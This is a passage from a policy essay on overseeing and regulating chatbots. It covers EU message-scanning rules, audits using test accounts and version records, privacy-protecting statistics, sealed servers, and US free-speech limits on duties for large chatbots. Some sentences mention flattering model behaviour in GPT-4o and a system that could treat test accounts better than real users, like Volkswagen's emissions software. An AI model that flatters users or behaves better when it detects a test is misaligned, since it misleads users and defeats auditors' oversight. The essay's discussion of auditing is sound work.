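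A messaging company could not use this exemption to search for plans to shoot people, because it covers neither that purpose nor the technique required. Software finds a known abuse image by comparing a digital fingerprint of each picture with a list of fingerprints, which does not require interpreting the picture. No such list exists for shooting plans, so software would have to interpret a violent story to determine whether it is a plan, and the regulation forbids interpreting text in this way.

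A chatbot company probably does not need the exemption, because the EU's confidentiality rules for messages are unlikely to cover a conversation solely between a user and a model. If lawmakers wanted to limit how such companies scan chats, the July conditions would be a good starting point, but lawmakers would have to remove the ban on understanding the text.

The permanent law is still in dispute. The European Commission's 2022 proposal would have let authorities order companies to scan messages, including encrypted ones. Negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted content, according to anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). At least nine governments want companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming. The Parliament wants to limit searches to specific users and known material, and to require a judge's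 permission.

On 1 December, a leaked document showed that Ireland, which chairs the governments' side, had proposed dropping the explicit protection for encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow software on people's phones to check messages before encrypting them, Reuter reports. Nearly 600 researchers signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026). The negotiators are due to meet on 8 December. If they fail to agree, the temporary exemption continues until 2028.

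### Testing the system with made-up conversations

A fault that affects every user will also turn up in a conversation that a tester invents, so nobody has to read a real one to find it. With test accounts, an auditor would work like this:

1. Open accounts that differ in one respect, such as the user's age, language or declared politics.
2. Send them all the same scripted questions, many times over, because the answers vary.
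3. Have people score the answers without knowing which account received them.
4. Compare the scores between accounts, and repeat the exercise after every update.

Asking the chatbot questions from test accounts is a good way to find political slant, or medical advice that is worse in Polish than in English. It would also catch flattery if the accounts differed only in the user's opinion. Rarer faults take more questions to find. If a fault affects 1% of answers, 300 questions give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95). If it affects one answer in 100,000, the auditor needs about 300,000 questions for the same chance.

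Scripts are also usually short, so they can miss safeguard failures that occur only in long conversations. A company could treat test accounts better than ordinary ones. Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars, using software that detected laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution only while they ran. Auditors would need accounts that look ordinary, and legal permission to use them where the terms of service forbid automated use.

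Auditors can also examine changes to the system. The company would keep a dated record of every edit to the system prompt and every new version of the model. Before release, an auditor would put a fixed set of questions to the old and new versions, and the company would have to explain any large difference in the answers. Auditors may only need to read the system prompt edits, because an instruction to bring up South Africa, like the one someone gave Grok in May 2025, is obvious.

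A new model is harder to check, because nobody can work out how it will behave by reading its billions of parameters. OpenAI tested the flattering version of GPT-4o before release, but had no test aimed at flattery. An outside auditor might have missed the problem too. The record would still have helped afterwards by showing which change came just before the complaints.

### Statistics and researchers

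Some problems appear only in how people use a chatbot, such as a rise in emotional attachment to it after an update. A provider can measure these with software that labels each conversation and passes on only the totals. OpenAI's estimates of how many users are in crisis are an example. Anthropic described a more general tool, Clio, in 2024. A model summarises each conversation without personal details, software groups similar summaries and discards small groups, and analysts see only what remains. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam.

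Small totals can still identify people, so a provider may add random noise to each one. Under a standard called differential privacy, removing any one person from the data may change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is a number the provider chooses. With ε = 0.1, that factor is about 1.1. If each user counts only once, suitable noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 14 people. This is negligible in a national total of 20,000. In a village where the true number is one, it makes the published figure useless, which protects that person's privacy but also prevents anyone from using the figure to find them.

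With this method, no human reads the chats, but software still goes through all of them. By the reasoning in the EU's scanning regulation, that already interferes with privacy. The interference is much milder if the results can't have consequences for the individual, and a regulator should insist on this condition. A regulator would also have to check the labels, for example by running the software on invented conversations whose correct labels it knows.

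Outside researchers could do some of this work. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, researchers who want internal data from a very large service apply to a national regulator, which for OpenAI is Ireland's. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and show that they can keep the data safe. If the regulator approves, it sends the company a request, and the company has 15 days to ask for changes, for instance to protect trade secrets.

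According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is already using this procedure to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. They add that OpenAI will have to publish an archive of its ads because it plans to sell advertising in ChatGPT across Europe. Researchers will be able to examine the ads in that archive without asking for anyone's chats.

Researchers studying a chatbot could ask for test results, records of changes and totals by country or age group. They could also invite people to donate their own conversations, which solves the problem of consent, but the people who donate are not representative of all users. A study of this kind takes months, so it could show that ChatGPT handles teenagers badly, but not in time to help a teenager who is in trouble now.

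None of these methods would have identified Van Rootselaar. They can test how the chatbot treats someone like her. A tester can pretend to be planning violence or suicide and see whether the model encourages it and whether the provider's software raises an alarm. Finding the actual person requires processing that person's words and deciding whom to tell.

### Assistants that the provider cannot see into

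End-to-end encryption works for messages because the company delivering them doesn't need to read them. A chatbot has to process a message to answer it, so encrypting the connection is not enough to stop the provider from reading the conversation. One solution is to run the model on the user's own phone or laptop, though phones can run only fairly small models.

Another solution is a sealed server, which can run bigger models. Apple introduced one for its assistant in 2024, and WhatsApp introduced a similar one in 2025 for features such as summaries of unread messages. The phone first checks a signed statement about the software running on the server, then encrypts the request so that only that software can read it. The server sends back an encrypted answer and deletes the data. If the hardware and software work as intended, the company's staff cannot read the request or the answer.

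EFF argues that AI features must not weaken encrypted messaging, and that a phone's built-in assistant should never read encrypted conversations unless the user opts in. Sealed servers partly address the security concern, but the user still has to decide whether the assistant may see messages that other people wrote in confidence.

Test accounts and audits of updates work equally well on sealed and unsealed systems, and Apple publishes the server software so that outsiders can inspect it. Statistics can be collected only if the sealed software does the counting, and human review and reports to the police stop. People who think OpenAI should have called the police in June 2025 will see this loss as a serious defect. It is also hard to prevent, because people who want to avoid monitoring can already download an open model, and those who plan carefully are the most likely to do so.

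A sealed or local assistant can still help someone in crisis. It has to interpret the user's words to answer them, so it can recognise a threat of suicide and suggest a helpline without informing anyone. But a government could require the same software to alert the company or the police, which would turn the phone into a tool for monitoring its owner. The German lawyers fear the same kind of monitoring for private messages.

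## Would American free-speech law allow duties that grow with reach?

The First Amendment limits what the government can make a speaker say or leave out, so American regulators could lose in court even if they could test a chatbot without reading anyone's conversations. What a duty required would matter more than how many people used the chatbot. Judges would probably accept some duties on widely used chatbots, such as telling people that they are talking to an AI, and reject others, such as giving both sides of every political question.

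A court would first ask whether a chatbot's answers are protected speech and, if so, whose speech they are. It would then ask whether the duty depends on the content of the answers. If it does, judges normally apply "strict scrutiny", which few laws survive because the government must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive way to serve it. A rule that applies regardless of content faces intermediate scrutiny, an easier test that the must-carry rules for cable television passed in 1997. A duty to state plain facts about a product can face an even easier test.

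### Is a chatbot's answer speech?

The best-known ruling comes from a federal court in Florida. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the app Character.AI, including one that imitated a queen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words. According to AEI, it relied on many earlier decisions that had protected media companies from claims that their speech led someone to suicide or murder.

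In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (May 2025), Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, because the company had compared chatbots with video games and social media without explaining why a model's words are expressive. She decided only that the company could argue on users' behalf that they have a right to receive the chatbots' "speech", although a news report published by the Free Speech Center says she found that they have this right. She also drew on a question Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised in 2024 about whether a human being has made an expressive choice if a platform asks an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leaves the decisions to the tool.

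The ruling resolved very little. Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, other judges do not have to follow her, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court had considered the question. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman thought early wins like this one might give plaintiffs "false hope". *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) cites two later decisions that rely on Barrett's opinion, but both concern social media. In one, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let California enforce most of its limits on personalised feeds for children.

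Barthold, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, argues that the First Amendment protects chatbot output for two reasons. The first is the reader's right to receive information. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held foreign communist propaganda, such as Corliss Lamont's copy of the *Peking Review*, until the addressee returned a card asking for it. By the same reasoning, people have a right to read a chatbot's answer even if no human wrote it. The second reason is that AI companies act as editors when they choose training data and decide what a model should refuse. When Google's image generator produced Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in early 2024, people blamed Google for the message.

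The free-speech group FIRE takes a similar view in *Same old playbook, new target*, attributing speech rights to the developer and the user, not the machine. FIRE objects, for example, to a New York bill that would fine providers when a "misleading" or "harmful" reply leads to demonstrable harm.

The argument based on the reader is the stronger of the two, although the *Peking Review*, unlike a chatbot's answers, was written by people. The reader-based argument covers answers that nobody at the company intended, and it applies equally to a chatbot with a hundred users and one with a billion. Under the editorial argument, awkwardly, a company that instructs its model to favour one political party has a better claim to protection than a company whose model became slanted by accident, because the first company has plainly chosen a message.

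### The case for treating it as a product

EPIC, a privacy group, argues that chatbots are products and that companies should be liable for the injuries their chatbots cause, as they would be for a charger that starts a fire. In early 2026, EPIC and two other groups published a model bill based on this idea, and more than 70 organisations have endorsed the bill. Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement by Garcia's lawyers, likewise describes the central issue as whether the model is a defective product.

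Conway's ruling was narrower. She treated Character.AI as a product only where the claims concerned the app's design, such as its failure to check ages, its lack of a way to report problems and its characters' human mannerisms. She did not extend this treatment to claims about the ideas in the messages.

That distinction will be hard to apply to bad advice. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit held that the publisher of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* was not liable to two people who needed liver transplants after relying on the book to decide which wild mushrooms to eat, because the ideas in a book are not a product. But the court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. A chatbot's advice to take leftover antibiotics for a cough looks much like the mushroom book's advice, while a safety filter that stops working in long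 conversations is more like a faulty chart.

Barthold replies that a chatbot's whole function is to produce speech, so a duty of care amounts to a duty to censor. This argument is persuasive against a rule about which opinions a model's output may contain, but much less so against age checks, which a company can add without changing the model's answers to adults.

Like the penalties for unlawful AI calls, ordinary liability grows with reach without any threshold.

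### Can a law single out the largest speakers?

In 2021 Texas and Florida passed laws to stop the largest social media platforms from suppressing opinions. The Texas law covered platforms with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States and barred them from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint. The Florida law covered platforms with more than $100 million in annual revenue or at least 100 million monthly users worldwide, and restricted how they could moderate posts by political candidates and news organisations. Both laws also required platforms to tell users why their posts were removed.

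In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws might cover, such as direct messages and email filters. But a majority explained that a platform acts as an editor when it ranks and removes posts according to its own standards, and that Texas could not override those choices to advance "its own vision of ideological balance". Barthold acknowledges that the ruling did not strictly require this explanation, though the justices meant it to guide the lower courts.

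The majority left open how to treat a feed that only gives users what their behaviour suggests they want and applies no standards of the platform's own. A chatbot that flatters its users may be doing something similar. The justices also did not decide whether states could require platforms to explain removals, or whether a state may impose extra duties on a speaker because it has more users.

Older newspaper cases suggest that a size threshold can make a law look suspicious. In 1934 Louisiana imposed a tax on advertising in newspapers that sold more than 20,000 copies a week. Only 13 papers were that large, and nearly all of them opposed Senator Huey Long, who controlled the state's politics. The Supreme Court struck down the tax in 1936. In 1983 it struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that exempted the first $100,000 worth each year. In 1974 the publishers of only 14 of the state's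 388 paid newspapers owed any tax, and one company paid about two-thirds of the total. The justices found no sign of a hostile motive in Minnesota, but they thought that a power to tax a few large papers was too easy to abuse.

The Court has been more tolerant of regulation when a speaker's size is part of the problem. The must-carry law required cable systems with more channels to carry more local stations, and it eased the requirement for the smallest systems. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the justices unanimously upheld a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. They justified treating the app differently by citing its "scale," the risk of foreign control, and the data it collected from 170 million Americans. They stressed that the decision was narrow, but it shows that a large audience can help justify a duty.

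A size threshold for chatbots would therefore be legally safest in a law about a harm that depends on size, such as a single fault that affects millions of people at once. It would be hardest to defend if most of the companies above it had displeased the politicians who set it.

### A duty to give both sides

Of the main proposals for regulating widely used AI, a modern fairness doctrine is the least likely to survive a First Amendment challenge. Such a law might require every chatbot with more than 50 million American users to present opposing views on controversial issues. It would plainly regulate content, because officials would have to decide which issues were controversial and whether an answer had treated the other side properly. *Red Lion* allowed such a rule only because broadcast frequencies were scarce, and after *Tornillo*, a chatbot's large audience would probably not justify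 one.

A duty that grows with reach would be more likely to survive a free-speech challenge if judges decided that a chatbot's answers were nobody's speech. Even then, users could object that the government was altering what they read.

The government has more freedom to set rules for the models it buys. President Trump's July 2025 order on "preventing woke AI in the federal government" requires the language models that agencies buy to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't favour "ideological dogmas", and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example. Barthold thinks the order "just might be constitutional", because the government can control its own speech, but that the same rule for everyone's models would not be. The order also lets vendors disclose their models' ideological judgements through documents such as the system prompt, which turns part of the neutrality rule into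 a disclosure rule.

The order could still affect the public. A company that does not want to maintain two versions of a model might change the one everyone uses to keep its federal contracts. If an agency demanded such a change, the company could cite a 2013 Supreme Court ruling that the government may not use funding to control what recipients say outside the programme it pays for.

Rules about accuracy have some of the same problems as rules about balance. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC 2026) asked for comments on a proposed policy statement on AI accuracy, which Trump had ordered the previous December. EFF (2026) objected that the statement would make the agency the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that the proposed disclaimers would worsen the problem. Checking a chatbot's answer about the maximum dose of a painkiller is fairly easy, but deciding whether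 its answer about immigration is accurate or slanted would often be a political judgement.

### A duty to serve everyone

A common-carrier duty that covered only accounts would bar a provider from turning away a gun shop or an abortion clinic because of its views. If the duty also covered answers, the model could not refuse a request, or answer it less helpfully, because of the viewpoint involved.

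The duty to open accounts has a fair chance of surviving. Selling a subscription expresses very little, and courts have long upheld laws that forbid businesses to reject customers for particular reasons. But the Supreme Court limited those laws in *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), when it held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples, because the custom sites would have been her own speech. A chatbot's answers are also custom-made. If they are the provider's speech, the provider might have to sell the gun shop an account but could still decide what the model would write for it.

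The duty to answer without regard to viewpoint would probably fail for that reason, though it has some judicial support. Andrew Oldham, an appeals court judge, argued that large platforms were common carriers when his court upheld the Texas law in 2022, and Justice Clarence Thomas has encouraged lower courts to consider the idea. But in *Moody* the Supreme Court set aside the 2022 decision, and the argument is weaker for chatbots than for social networks because a chatbot composes its own replies.

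Barthold also warns supporters of carrier rules to imagine how their opponents would use them. A rule against viewpoint discrimination would protect users who wanted help with a racist pamphlet as well as those who wanted help with a petition.

### Duties to disclose and test

Disclosure duties are the most likely to survive, provided that they require facts. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that Ohio could require a lawyer who advertised that losing clients would owe no legal fees to add that they might owe court costs. Since then, courts have generally let governments require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell, unless the burden is excessive. A notice that the user is talking to an AI fits this rule well, and so does a report on how many people use a chatbot.

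Two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2024 show how a reporting duty can fail:

- In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, California had required social media companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue to report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The judges thought this probably forced companies to express opinions on contested subjects, and applied strict scrutiny.
- In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, California had required online businesses to assess whether their services could expose children to harmful content, and to plan how to reduce the risk. The judges concluded that the state was probably making companies censor on its behalf.

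A duty copied from the EU's Digital Services Act, to assess and reduce a chatbot's risks to elections and public debate, would face both objections. A duty to test for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can break into a hospital's computers, is easier to defend because the government does not have to approve or disapprove of any opinion, but it doesn't depend on the number of users. This is a problem for people who want rules based on reach, because American courts are least willing to let the government regulate influence on public opinion.

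Florida has asked a court to go beyond testing and bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If a model's output is speech, OpenAI could call this order a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs, which courts almost never allow. If the model is a product, the order would look more like an ordinary attempt to keep a dangerous product off the market.

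### The FCC and a national disclosure standard

The Trump administration has used free-speech arguments against state disclosure laws while considering a federal disclosure standard. An executive order of 11 December 2025 told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws. The list had to include any that compelled disclosures in violation of the First Amendment, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Within 90 days of the list, the FCC was to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

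Commerce missed its 11 March 2026 deadline and had still not published the list by 24 April, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). FedScoop reported that the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, told lawmakers the agency would open the proceeding and was "open-minded" about the result. The FCC does not appear to have adopted a standard since. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), published on 29 November, reviews the main federal attempts over the previous year to override state AI laws and mentions no FCC action.

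The FCC may not have the power to set such a standard. It had already raised the subject of state AI laws in September 2025, in an inquiry about building wired networks. California's attorney general and 23 others objected (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025). They argued that if the FCC could override any state rule that touched the use of AI, it could stop a state court from disciplining a lawyer who electronically filed a brief full of invented citations. EPIC (2026) and two other groups argued that Congress had never given the FCC this authority. The groups are probably right, since the FCC could not even keep broadband companies under its carrier rules. A federal standard would also have to pass the same First Amendment test as a state law.

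Congress can override state laws. Broadband Breakfast describes a bipartisan House bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. It would preserve state protections for minors and rules for companies that deploy AI. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting states keep stricter laws. Congress may therefore replace state disclosure duties that could survive a free-speech challenge.

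### Would competition make content rules unnecessary?

Opponents of content rules can argue that people who dislike a chatbot's answers can use another one. The public's reaction to Google's strange historical images supports this argument, because Google paused and changed the feature without a regulator's order. Competition also lets people choose a chatbot whose opinions they like, which a rule requiring every model to be neutral would prevent.

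But those images were easy to recognise as wrong. People can't respond to a slight political slant they don't notice, and switching helps less if rival models share it. Leaving is also harder for someone whose chatbot remembers years of conversations. The companies behind ChatGPT and Gemini also supply models to many other businesses, so a different app may run on the same model.

This concentration is a better argument for competition law than for content rules. In 1945 the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not protect the Associated Press, a news agency owned by newspapers, from an antitrust case over rules that helped its members keep competitors out. The justices reasoned that the public needs news from many different sources. In September 2025 a federal judge who had found that Google illegally monopolised internet search barred it from exclusive deals to distribute several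 products, including its Gemini app. The judge could order this without considering whether Gemini's answers were balanced.

Competition cases are slow, though, and judges are cautious about the strongest remedies. Lau and colleagues report that in September 2026 another federal judge refused to break up Google's advertising technology business. Competition also does little for people in crisis, who are unlikely to compare several chatbots before using one.
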